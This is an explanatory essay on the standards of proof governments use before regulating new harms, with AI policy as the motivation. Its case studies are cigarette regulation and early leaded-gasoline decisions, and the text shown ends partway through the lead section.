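# How much evidence governments wait for before regulating emerging AI harms

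## What does "enough evidence" mean when a government decides whether to act?

Governments regulate products to prevent harm, and with a new product they usually have to decide before anyone knows how much harm it does. They now face this decision with artificial intelligence (AI). Some harms from AI systems have already happened and others are predictions, and politicians, companies and researchers disagree about how much proof a government should have before it makes rules. Officials faced similar disagreements over cigarettes, lead in gasoline, computerised share trading and children's use of social media.

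Nearly everyone in these disputes wants "enough evidence", but they can mean different things by it. The phrase doesn't specify who must provide the evidence, how convincing it must be, or what the government plans to do with it.

### Burden and standard

The burden of proof, the duty to supply the evidence, can fall on those who allege harm or on those who claim safety. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first show the regulator that it is safe and effective. Most other consumer goods can go on sale without this proof, and the government has to show a danger afterwards. The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a product is safe, because the side with the burden then loses.

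The evidentiary standard is the kind and amount of evidence a decision-maker requires before acting. Courts have defined such standards in the most detail. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a mentally ill man to hospital against his will, the U.S. Supreme Court described three. In an ordinary dispute over money, the plaintiff needs a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not, and the two sides share the risk of error about equally. A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so society bears almost all the risk of error. "Clear and convincing" evidence lies in between, and courts require it in some fraud cases and in deportations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) reports the probabilities that some theorists attach to these standards: above 50 per cent for the lowest, 75 to 80 for the middle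 one, and perhaps 95 for the highest. Many legal scholars reject the numbers, but the order is generally accepted. The same facts can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but the victim's family then sued him over the same death and won.

*Addington* is closer to a regulator's problem than the Simpson trials are, since Texas wanted to confine the man partly for what he might do in future. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was too little to justify locking someone up indefinitely. It also refused to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet that standard, and people who needed treatment would go without it. The Court settled on the middle standard. The same reasoning applies to any prediction of harm, because adopting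 a standard that no obtainable evidence could meet amounts to deciding never to act.

### Scientific proof and grounds for action

Scientists who study human populations never reach final proof of a cause. They see that an exposure and an illness occur together and infer that one produces the other, which is why Lucas and McMichael, in *Association or causation*, call causation an interpretation. A scientist can leave the inference open for decades while waiting for better data, but an official who waits is choosing to keep things as they are. Phillips and Goodman point out in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* that this is also a decision, and that it has victims if the harm is real.

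S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped run the company's campaign of delay and later broke with it. "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay," he wrote. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him to argue against holding AI rules to a high evidentiary standard. Green thought governments should instead do whatever is reasonable in the circumstances. That is probably right, but it gives an official no way to tell a reasonable restriction from a panicky one.

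### What each kind of evidence can show

The first sign of trouble is often a case report, in which a doctor, a user or an engineer describes something that went wrong. In 1961, doctors' reports of babies born with severely shortened limbs led to the withdrawal of thalidomide, a drug that many women had taken for nausea in pregnancy. Case reports work well when the injury is rare and striking. But regulators can't use them to calculate how common a harm is, or to tell whether a product caused an everyday complaint, such as poor sleep, that might have happened anyway.

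In an observational study, researchers compare rates of an outcome between people who use a product and people who do not, without assigning anyone to either group. The weakness of this method is confounding, which means that something else associated with the exposure may be the real cause. The statistician R. A. Fisher raised this objection to the early research on smoking and lung cancer. Nineteen investigations had by then agreed with one another, but Fisher, in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, dismissed them as "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". He was wrong about cigarettes, but his reasoning was sound, because repeating a study does not correct a flaw that all the earlier studies share.

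Experimenters avoid confounding by deciding who receives the exposure, ideally at random. They often can't do this with suspected harms, because no ethics committee would let them assign teenagers to ten years of smoking, for example. They use animals or short trials on volunteers instead, and then have to argue that the results carry over to ordinary life, which they may not. Lucas and McMichael warn that even in good trials on people, researchers may control bias only by studying a group that is too small or too unlike the general population.

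Models and expert forecasts are the two kinds of evidence that can address harm that has not happened yet. A modeller assumes a mechanism and calculates what would follow from it. Research on the ozone layer and global warming began this way, according to Casper and colleagues. Scientists predicted the damage first, which led them to look for it. If the assumed mechanism is wrong, the answer is wrong too, however precise it looks. A forecaster states how probable an event is, often by a given date, and can do so even without data or an agreed model. But a single forecast is almost impossible to check. If someone gives an event a 10 per cent chance, neither outcome shows whether that estimate was right. Only a long record of forecasts can show whether the events that person rates at 10 per cent happen about one time in ten.

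### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can fail to act on a real danger (a missed harm) or act on a danger that is not real (a false alarm). If the evidence stays the same, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

An invented example makes the trade visible. Suppose 100 new chemicals come to market and 20 of them are harmful. Tests sort them into three groups:

| Result of the tests | Chemicals | Harmful | Harmless |
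|---|---|---|---|
| Strong suspicion | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Moderate suspicion | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Weak suspicion | 70 | 3 | 67 |

A regulator who bans chemicals only on strong suspicion raises 1 false alarm and misses 11 harmful chemicals. Banning on moderate suspicion as well cuts the missed harms to 3 but raises the false alarms to 13. No cut-off avoids this trade-off. Vecchione (2011) notes more generally that rules designed to avoid one type of error can make other errors more likely and so expose the public to danger. Better evidence can reduce one error without increasing the other. If a new test could separate the 8 harmful chemicals in the moderate-suspicion group from the 12 harmless ones, the regulator could cut the missed harms to 3 with only 1 false alarm.

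Scientific convention guards mainly against false alarms. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. This limits false alarms when there is no effect, but it doesn't limit missed harms, which depend on how large the study is. If a product doubles the risk of a disease that strikes one person in 10,000 each year, researchers who follow 10,000 users for a year should expect two cases instead of one. But even if the product were harmless, they would see two or more cases about a quarter of the time. A study of this size would fail to find a significant effect from the doubled risk about six times in seven. A minister who then announced that "studies found no link" would be telling the truth, but would mislead people into thinking the product had been shown to be safe.

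### From association to cause, and from cause to action

The classic treatment of these problems is a lecture that the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave in London in January 1965 to doctors concerned with illness at work. With Richard Doll, he had carried out some of the main research on smoking and lung cancer. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, asked what one should look at before concluding that an association is causal, and offered nine "viewpoints":

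1. Strength: how much more common is the illness among people with the exposure? Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers.
2. Consistency: have different researchers found the link in different places and by different methods?
3. Specificity: does it appear only in particular groups and for particular diseases?
4. Temporality: did the exposure come first?
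5. Biological gradient: does more exposure go with more illness?
6. Plausibility: does known biology suggest a mechanism?
7. Coherence: does a causal reading fit what else is known about the disease?
8. Experiment: does the illness decline when someone removes the exposure?
9. Analogy: has something similar done similar harm before?

Hill's second viewpoint partly answers Fisher. Hill conceded that repeating a study exactly adds little, and relied instead on similar results from different study designs. On smoking, 29 studies started with patients and looked back, and 7 started with healthy people and followed them forward. The two designs are prone to different errors, though both are observational.

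Hill said that none of his nine viewpoints was indispensable, and he rejected "hard-and-fast rules of evidence". Later writers make an exception for temporality, since a cause has to precede its effect. Hill's own best example fails several of the nine. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales, sixteen died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with one expected from national death rates. Eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected fraction of one. Hill had no difficulty calling this a grave industrial hazard, even though nobody had identified the substance responsible, animal experiments had until recently given no support, and there was no parallel investigation anywhere else.

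The list became a checklist anyway. The US Environmental Protection Agency recommends it in its 2005 guidelines on carcinogens, according to *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences*, and Rosner (2015) describes American lawyers using it to get the other side's expert witnesses disqualified. The lawyers' use reverses the list's purpose, because a high score is a reason to believe in a cause, but a low score may only mean that nobody has done the studies. The viewpoints also came out of research on tar, dust and tobacco smoke, which act on the body fairly directly, and Lucas and McMichael doubt how well the viewpoints work for less direct influences such as poverty or the design of cities. Social media's effects look more like these indirect influences, since they would run through people's habits and social lives.

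Far fewer people cite the last page of the lecture, where Hill discussed when to act on evidence. He said that the consequences should affect the decision to act but not the scientific judgment about cause, and so we need "differential standards before we convict". On relatively slight evidence, one might restrict a drug for morning sickness in pregnancy, because little is lost if the suspicion proves mistaken. Fair evidence would be enough to replace a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace with a safer one. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel at home that they dislike, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar that they enjoy.

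The principle has held up better than the examples. Phillips and Goodman object that Hill dismissed what pregnant women themselves might want, and they recall Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that left the market under suspicion and was later cleared. In all three examples, Hill also considered the losses from acting wrongly but not the losses from wrongly failing to act. Rosner considers the latter in his reading of the first example, where he takes the thalidomide disaster to be the reason for acting on slight evidence, since the injury is terrible even if the chance of it is small. The same reasoning weakens the case for waiting for very strong evidence on smoking, which was killing people in very large numbers. A usable rule has to weigh the two kinds of loss against each other, and decision theorists have a formula that turns their ratio into the minimum probability of harm that justifies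 acting. Phillips and Goodman, without using a formula, would let a government ban an easily replaced chemical on a 50-50 chance that it is dangerous.

### Precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of views on which serious possible harm can justify action before anyone has proved it. Its best-known statement is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, where governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Versions of the principle differ on who carries the burden of proof and what standard they must meet. Penn State's *The Precautionary and Risk Based Principles* describes a weak version in which those who want the precaution still carry the burden, need some evidence of how likely and how severe the harm is, and must take costs into account. This version lowers the standard of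 proof. Stronger versions move the burden to whoever wants to sell the product, and the strongest accepts no environmental risk, regardless of costs or benefits.

Phillips and Goodman argue against the strong form. They say that forbidding everything until someone proves it safe has the same flaw as permitting everything until someone proves harm, because both base the decision on ignorance and differ only in the default. This objection doesn't apply to the weak form, which calls for roughly the same weighing of costs that they recommend.

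### Rules about what, and rules about how

How much evidence a government needs also depends on the kind of rule. Substantive regulation governs what a firm may make, sell or do, through bans, limits and licences. Process regulation governs how a firm works, including what it must test, write down or report. Casper and colleagues give the example of food, where banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. The labelling requirement lets the manufacturer go on selling the same product.

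They conclude from this that thin evidence can be a fair reason to delay a ban, but is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because testing and incident reports produce the missing evidence. In the chemicals example, these rules pay for the better test. The argument is strongest for cheap requirements, such as registering a product with the government, and weakens somewhat as the requirements grow. Independent testing is expensive, and a rule that stops a firm from selling until it passes the tests is effectively a licence, so it needs as much evidence as a licence does.

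### Comparing one case with another

Four questions help compare cases as different as gasoline and share trading: who had to prove what, with what kind of evidence, to what degree of certainty, and to justify which measure. In *Addington*, the state had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a man was mentally ill and needed confinement. It relied on psychiatrists and his past conduct, and the measure was indefinite commitment to a hospital. Regulators seldom state their standard so openly, so one usually has to infer it from what they knew when they acted and what they already knew during any earlier period of inaction.

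Three dates go with the questions. The first credible warning is when someone with relevant knowledge publicly gave reasons for concern that others could check. The first official finding is when a government body concluded that the harm was real or likely. The first binding measure is the first rule or order that firms had to obey, which excludes advice, warnings by officials and voluntary promises. The lag is the time from the first credible warning to the first binding measure.

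The first date is the less reliable one. Every new technology attracts warnings, and those that came true are much easier to find afterwards than those that didn't, so a list of famous disasters will make governments look slower than they are. A long delay also doesn't prove that a government made a mistake. Waiting may have been right if the early evidence was weak and the proposed measure was a ban, but the same delay is harder to excuse if people had asked only for a test or a label.

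## What proof came before the first cigarette laws?

Lung cancer killed 612 people in England and Wales in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Some pathologists thought that doctors had simply become better at recognising the disease. Others believed the increase was real and suspected exhaust fumes, tarred roads, certain jobs or tobacco. Smoking was hard to test as a cause because almost every man smoked.

### The studies of 1950

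Five research teams published case-control studies of smoking and lung cancer in 1950, according to *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report* (Alberg, Shopland and Cummings, 2014). In a case-control study, researchers start with people who already have a disease, find similar people who do not, and ask both groups about their past. They can get an answer within a year or two, even for a disease that takes decades to develop. But its accuracy depends on people's memories and on a fair comparison group.

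For *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill sent interviewers to twenty London hospitals. For each lung cancer patient, the interviewer also questioned a patient of the same sex and about the same age who was in hospital for something other than cancer. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the other group.

The small difference in the proportion of smokers between the two groups implies a very large effect. The odds of being a smoker were 647 to 2 among the men with lung cancer and 622 to 27 among the men without it, which gives an odds ratio of about 14. For a rare disease the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so smokers were developing lung cancer at roughly 14 times the rate of non-smokers. The estimate is rough because the cancer group included only two non-smokers, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs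 from about 3 to 59. Doll and Hill also estimated, on assumptions they called speculative, that people over 45 who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day had about 50 times the risk of non-smokers.

Doll and Hill then looked for ways they might have been misled. The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. But 209 patients whom the interviewers believed had lung cancer turned out not to have it, and their reported smoking habits were like those of the comparison group. Doll and Hill could not explain why lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than the others to say they inhaled (62 per cent against 67). They published the result anyway, and Fisher later used it against them.

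In a 1950 paper in the *British Medical Journal*, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in producing lung cancer. An editorial in the same issue, *Cigarettes and Cancer*, called smoking the most likely of the suspected causes.

### Cohort studies and the hidden cause

The next step was to start with healthy people. In a cohort study, researchers record who smokes and then record who dies and of what, so a diagnosis cannot influence what people say about their smoking. Doll and Hill did this with British doctors. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society recruited about 188,000 men aged 50 to 69, and within about 20 months they found a considerably higher death rate among the regular cigarette smokers.

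By 1964, seven cohort studies had covered 1,123,000 men, of whom 37,391 had died. At the non-smokers' rate, about 170 of the cigarette smokers would have died of lung cancer. The actual number was 1,833, or 10.8 times as many. Case-control studies also showed a very large effect. In 1956 the statistician Jerome Cornfield combined 14 of them and calculated a pooled odds ratio of 7.5, in what Alberg and colleagues think was probably the first meta-analysis.

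Neither design ruled out Fisher's suggestion that some inherited trait might make people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to cancer. Cornfield and five colleagues answered him in 1959 with some simple algebra. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. Call the share of smokers who carry it *p*₁ and the share of non-smokers *p*₀. The smokers' cancer rate, divided by the non-smokers' rate, is then

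(1 + *p*₁(*k* − 1)) / (1 + *p*₀(*k* − 1)).

This ratio can never exceed *k* or *p*₁/*p*₀. To make harmless cigarettes look as if they raised the risk ninefold, the gene would have to raise the risk at least ninefold and be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If one non-smoker in five carried it, the explanation would fail even if every smoker did, because the ratio could not go above five. Nobody had found a factor nearly that strong. The gene theory also did not easily explain why risk fell among people who gave up smoking, since giving up does not change anyone's genes.

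In 1950 it was reasonable to doubt that smoking caused lung cancer, because case-control studies were unfamiliar and the finding on inhaling was puzzling. By the end of the decade, doubters had to assume that some other cause, which nobody could identify, had as strong an effect as smoking appeared to have.

### Five reviews, one answer

Four expert groups reviewed the evidence between 1957 and 1962, and all concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Britain's Medical Research Council called cause and effect "the most reasonable interpretation" in 1957. An American study group, sponsored by two federal research institutes and two health charities, reported in 1958 that the evidence established causation "beyond reasonable doubt". Cornfield's group followed in 1959 and the Royal College of Physicians of London in 1962.

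The US government had also concluded that excessive smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. Leroy Burney, the Surgeon General (the head of the US Public Health Service), announced this in July 1957 and repeated it in stronger terms in 1959. Neither statement required cigarette companies to do anything.

His successor, Luther Terry, set up a new committee in 1962, after four health organisations petitioned President Kennedy and the Royal College published its report. *Introduction, Summaries, and Conclusions* (1964), the committee's own account, describes how he chose its ten members. Health bodies, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, drew up a list of more than 150 scientists. Each organisation could strike any name without giving a reason, and they took care to remove anyone who had taken a public position on smoking.

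This made the committee hard to attack, but it also excluded most people who had studied the subject. Donald Shopland, who joined the committee's staff soon after high school, told the Cancer History Project that the members spent their first two meetings working out what to do with about 7,000 studies. He recalled that the first draft of the cancer chapter overemphasized genetics, and that Leonard Schuman, the committee's epidemiologist, took 30 days off work to rework it.

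The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health considered 29 case-control studies, seven cohort studies, autopsies and animal experiments. All but one of the case-control studies had found more smokers among the lung cancer patients than among the controls. The committee settled in advance on five criteria for a causal link: consistency, strength, specificity, timing and coherence. Hill included all five in his longer list in 1965. In *Criteria for Judgment* (1964), the committee wrote that "statistical methods cannot establish proof of a causal relationship" and that causation was a matter of judgement. It concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men.

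The report applied a lower standard to heart disease. According to its *Summaries and Conclusions* (1964), a causal role for smoking in coronary disease was "not proven", but it was "more prudent from the public health viewpoint" to assume one than to wait for certainty. This precautionary reasoning mattered because coronary disease accounted for 45 per cent of the extra deaths among smokers in the cohort studies, while lung cancer accounted for only 16 per cent.

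The committee stated separately that the hazard was important enough "to warrant appropriate remedial action", but didn't say what action. Terry and the organisations he consulted had left that question for a second phase, but it ended up with Congress. The committee had also found no way to measure the benefits of smoking, so it declined to weigh them against the harm for the population as a whole. Its report therefore gave legislators no help in deciding how much restriction the danger justified.

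### What the proof bought

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, acted first. In June 1964 it issued a rule that would have required cigarette packs and advertisements to state that smoking is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Congress replaced the rule before it took effect.

The *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965) required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" from 1 January 1966. The warning used "may" even though one expert group had already judged the evidence to be beyond reasonable doubt. The act also barred any other authority from requiring a different health statement on packs, even a stronger one, and until July 1969 it barred any required health statement in the advertising of labelled cigarettes. One of its declared aims was to protect commerce "to the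 maximum extent" consistent with informing the public.

In 1970, Congress passed a second act that banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971. It also barred states from imposing their own health-based rules on cigarette advertising. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this second provision blocked some lawsuits by smokers who said the companies' advertising should have warned them more clearly.

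No federal agency had power over the cigarette itself. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, claimed that power because it considered nicotine a drug, and it restricted sales and marketing to minors. Tobacco companies sued, and the FDA lost five to four in the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), partly because its evidence of harm was so strong. The FDA could allow drugs and devices onto the market only if they were safe, and it had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. The majority reasoned that if the FDA had authority over cigarettes, it would have to ban them. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale, so the majority concluded that Congress could not have meant to give the FDA this authority.

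### The burden moves to the maker

In 2009, Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco products through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which reversed the burden of proof for new products. To get permission to sell a new tobacco product, a company must first show that marketing it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", the test at issue in the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C.* (2024). The FDA considers the whole population, including smokers who might quit cigarettes by switching to the product and young people who might start using nicotine because of it.

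Products already on the market by February 2007 are exempt from this burden of proof, so an ordinary cigarette from that time can stay on sale, while a new e-cigarette that may be much less harmful needs authorisation. The act also forbids the FDA from banning all cigarettes. Requiring strict proof only for new products therefore protects the most dangerous product from competition, a harm that a regulator looking only at the new product would miss.

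Most of the litigation since 2025 has been about how the FDA may apply this test to flavoured e-cigarettes. The agency had rejected applications for lack of good evidence that the flavours' extra benefit to adult smokers, compared with tobacco-flavoured products, outweighed their appeal to teenagers. The makers complained that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points to an internal FDA memo from July 2021, ten months after the application deadline, which called it a "fatal flaw" for an application to include neither a randomised trial nor a study following users over time. The FDA says it did not use that rule in the decisions at issue. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled largely in the agency's favour, as Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*. Two months later the court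 allowed shops that would sell the products to challenge FDA refusals too, which gave the industry more choice about where to sue.

In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that the Supreme Court had corrected, ruled against the FDA again on a different ground. It held that the agency's repeated refusals amounted to a general rule, which the FDA should have proposed and opened to public comment, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*. The decision overturned refusals covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products, as Anderson reports in *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (2026). Makers still carry the burden of proof, but the FDA has to state publicly what will meet that burden.

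The FDA has also relaxed the requirement itself, with a new enforcement policy that lets e-cigarettes onto the market before they have passed the review. Paediatricians, public health groups and parents have sued to stop the policy, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*. Subsidiaries of the tobacco companies Altria and R.J. Reynolds complain instead that the FDA's reviews take years longer than the law allows while illegal Chinese products flood the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. A burden of proof restrains sellers only if the regulator can judge applications in reasonable time and remove products whose makers never applied.

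### How the industry used the demand for proof

In January 1954 the main American cigarette companies ran a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. For decades afterwards they publicly maintained that the question remained open.

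Internal documents that came out through leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s show that people inside the companies thought otherwise. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the literature for the company and found that clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was in the business of selling it. Six months later the Surgeon General's committee, which did not have his memo, classed smoking as a habit and not an addiction. A 1969 Brown & Williamson paper used the phrase "Doubt is our product" to describe the strategy.

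The strategy worked because the companies never had to specify what would count as proof. A randomised experiment was out of the question, so they could always ask for another study. The industry also paid prominent critics of the evidence, including Fisher, according to Alberg and colleagues. Alan Blum, a physician and historian of tobacco, told the Cancer History Project that the American Medical Association stayed almost silent on smoking from 1964 to 1979 while it took $18 million from the industry for research. The funding kept objections in public view after researchers had dealt with them. It does not make Fisher's argument wrong, though, and Cornfield had to answer that argument on its merits.

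In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the tobacco companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. The documents are conclusive about the deception but are weaker evidence of how much sooner Congress would have acted without it. This is because tobacco was also a large employer with powerful allies in the tobacco-growing states, and about two-thirds of American men smoked regularly in 1955.

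### Second-hand smoke: weaker evidence, faster rules

The evidence that other people's tobacco smoke harms non-smokers was much weaker. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to smokers had more lung cancer than those married to non-smokers. In its 1992 assessment of passive smoking, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pooled eleven American studies of this kind and estimated that women married to smokers had a 19 per cent higher risk. It attributed about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers to other people's smoke.

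The tobacco industry attacked the statistics. The EPA had reported a 90 per cent confidence interval, from 1.04 to 1.35, where most researchers would have used 95 per cent, and critics accused it of loosening its standard to get a significant result. The EPA replied that it was testing only for an increase in risk, because smoke was already known to cause cancer in smokers, and that a one-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level corresponds to a 90 per cent interval. Calculated from the published figures, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 1.02 to 1.39. This still just excludes 1, the value for no effect, so the result would have been significant by either standard.

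Confounding was a more serious problem. Cornfield's algebra helps rule it out as the explanation for a tenfold risk, but does little to rule it out for an increase of 19 per cent. Suppose some feature of diet doubles the risk of lung cancer, and half the women married to smokers have it but only 26 per cent of the other women do. That alone would produce a relative risk of 1.19. The EPA's best reply was the evidence on smokers, since non-smokers were inhaling many of the same carcinogens in smaller amounts. Later research supported the EPA, and the Surgeon General's 2006 report put the increase in lung cancer risk from living with a smoker at 20 to 30 per cent.

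Tobacco companies and growers sued, and in 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina, William Osteen, struck out the assessment's lung cancer chapters. He found that the EPA had selected its evidence and departed from its own methods to reach a conclusion it had already chosen. An appeals court reversed him in 2002 without ruling on the science. It held that the companies could not challenge the assessment in this way because it was not a regulation and did not require anyone to do anything.

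Governments passed binding rules before the argument over secondhand smoke was settled, and in some cases before it began. Minnesota restricted smoking in most public places in 1975, before Hirayama's study, partly for the comfort of non-smokers. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights from 1988. People accepted these rules on less evidence because the people at risk had not chosen to smoke and smokers only had to wait or go outside.

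### Four answers and the lag

| | Warning label (1965) | New products (since 2009) | Second-hand smoke (1975 to 1992) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to prove what | Researchers and officials, that smoking causes disease | The maker, that selling the product protects public health | Those who wanted limits, that smoke harms or bothers bystanders |
| Kind of evidence | Case-control and cohort studies, autopsies, animal tests | The maker's own studies of users and likely users | Small effects in observational studies, plus the known danger to smokers |
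| Degree of certainty | Very high: "beyond reasonable doubt" by 1958 | No fixed level; the FDA judges the overall balance | Moderate, and for the earliest rules low |
| Measure | A mild warning on the pack | Permission to sell | Limits on where people may smoke |

The best date for the first credible warning about smoking itself is 1950. The German physician Franz Müller had reported a link in 1939, but he had only 86 patients with lung cancer and a comparison group of the same size. Doll and Hill published their paper in September 1950. The first official American finding came in July 1957, and the first binding federal measure came in January 1966, a little over 15 years after the paper. For more than half of that time, the government already believed that cigarettes caused cancer. Italy, with much the same evidence, had moved to forbid tobacco advertising by 1962.

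Stronger measures took even longer. The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising came 20 years after Doll and Hill's paper, and the FDA gained authority over tobacco almost 59 years after it. The United Kingdom's generational ban will permanently prohibit shops from selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, when the oldest people it covers turn 18.

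## Why was leaded gasoline allowed in 1926 and restricted in 1973?

In 1921, chemists at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of gasoline stopped engine "knock", the mistimed burning that kept carmakers from building more efficient engines. Physicians had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous. A US government committee studied the new fuel and in 1926 found no grounds for banning it. In 1973 the government ordered refiners to remove most of the lead. No one had proved by either date that lead from car exhausts was making the general public ill, so better evidence explains only part of the change.

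### Factory deaths and a one-day conference

The first warnings came privately in 1922, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets and be a "serious menace to the public health". The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked GM whether it had considered the danger. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken" (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923.

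In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died within days of one another, after hallucinating and becoming violent. Others had already died at GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, and at a DuPont factory. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline, as Kovarik (2005) recounts in *Ethyl*. The Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to market the lead additive, stopped selling it on 5 May 1925. By then about 300 million gallons of the fuel had reached the market.

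The men who died had worked with concentrated tetraethyl lead. Motorists bought it heavily diluted, and everyone else was exposed to it through exhaust and dust, so the deaths were poor evidence of the risk to the public. Cumming called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925 to consider that risk. He began by telling the companies, unions, health officials and professors present that no federal law gave his service jurisdiction over the additive, even if it proved harmful. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) also records his confidence, based on assurances he had received, that legal force would be unnecessary in that case. Only states and cities could restrict the fuel, so at the federal level the public depended on those assurances.

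Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought this gap in the law was far more important than the question of lead. If gasoline were a food, he said, the government would already have the power it needed. He proposed asking Congress to let a federal body investigate such substances and advise on them. Forty-five years later, Congress gave a federal agency the power to restrict fuel additives on health grounds.

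Henderson also made the medical argument that would decide a court case in 1976. Lead accumulates in the body, and many house painters and typesetters already carried about as much as they could tolerate. A little more from gasoline could make them ill, even if the lead from gasoline would have harmed nobody by itself.

The two sides disagreed about who had the burden of proof. A doctor named Touart, who had treated some of the poisoned workers, wanted the fuel kept off the market "until it is conclusively shown that it is not poisonous". Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department replied that 27 months of public use would have revealed any poisonings. Few people knew that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. His argument works for quick and obvious injuries, but not for a poison that builds up over years.

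Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, urged the companies to find another additive. Midgley had said that no other was known to science, but Kovarik shows from company papers that GM and Standard Oil had studied alcohol and benzene for years. The conference closed after one day without examining either. With a good substitute available, a mistaken ban would have done much less harm, so weaker evidence could have justified a ban. It is less clear how good the substitutes were, since Midgley had estimated in 1921 that alcohol made from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon.

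### The study of 252 men

At the conference's request, Cumming appointed seven experts and asked them to report by January if possible. Their investigators examined 252 men in Ohio during the autumn of 1925. They looked for lead in the men's faeces and for "stippled" red blood cells, which have specks that can be a sign of lead absorption. The committee's report to the U.S. Public Health Service (1926) gives these results:

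| Group | Men | High lead in faeces | Stippled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, unleaded fuel | 36 | 6% | 12% |
| Drivers, leaded fuel | 77 | 2% | 12% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, unleaded fuel | 21 | 6% | 24% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded fuel | 57 | 15% | 46% |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | 83% | 93% |

The study was careful in some ways. A physician gave each man a random number, and the other examiners did not know who had used leaded fuel. Doll and Hill's interviewers were not blinded in this way when they studied smoking 25 years later. The study also included the factory group, in which lead poisoning was known to exist, to check that the tests could detect it.

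The drivers who used leaded fuel had absorbed no more lead than the other drivers. The garage workers who used it apparently had absorbed more, and the committee thought the fuel was probably responsible. But none of the 134 men who used leaded fuel had recognisable lead poisoning.

That result was weaker than it sounds. If one man in 50 had been developing lead poisoning, a sample of 134 would still have contained no cases about one time in 15. The men had been exposed for about two years on average, and the study included no women or children. For the general public, the committee had little more than a tentative estimate by one member, Reid Hunt, based on an Ethyl laboratory test suggesting that 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine. Kovarik notes that independent researchers measured far higher concentrations in the air in the 1960s.

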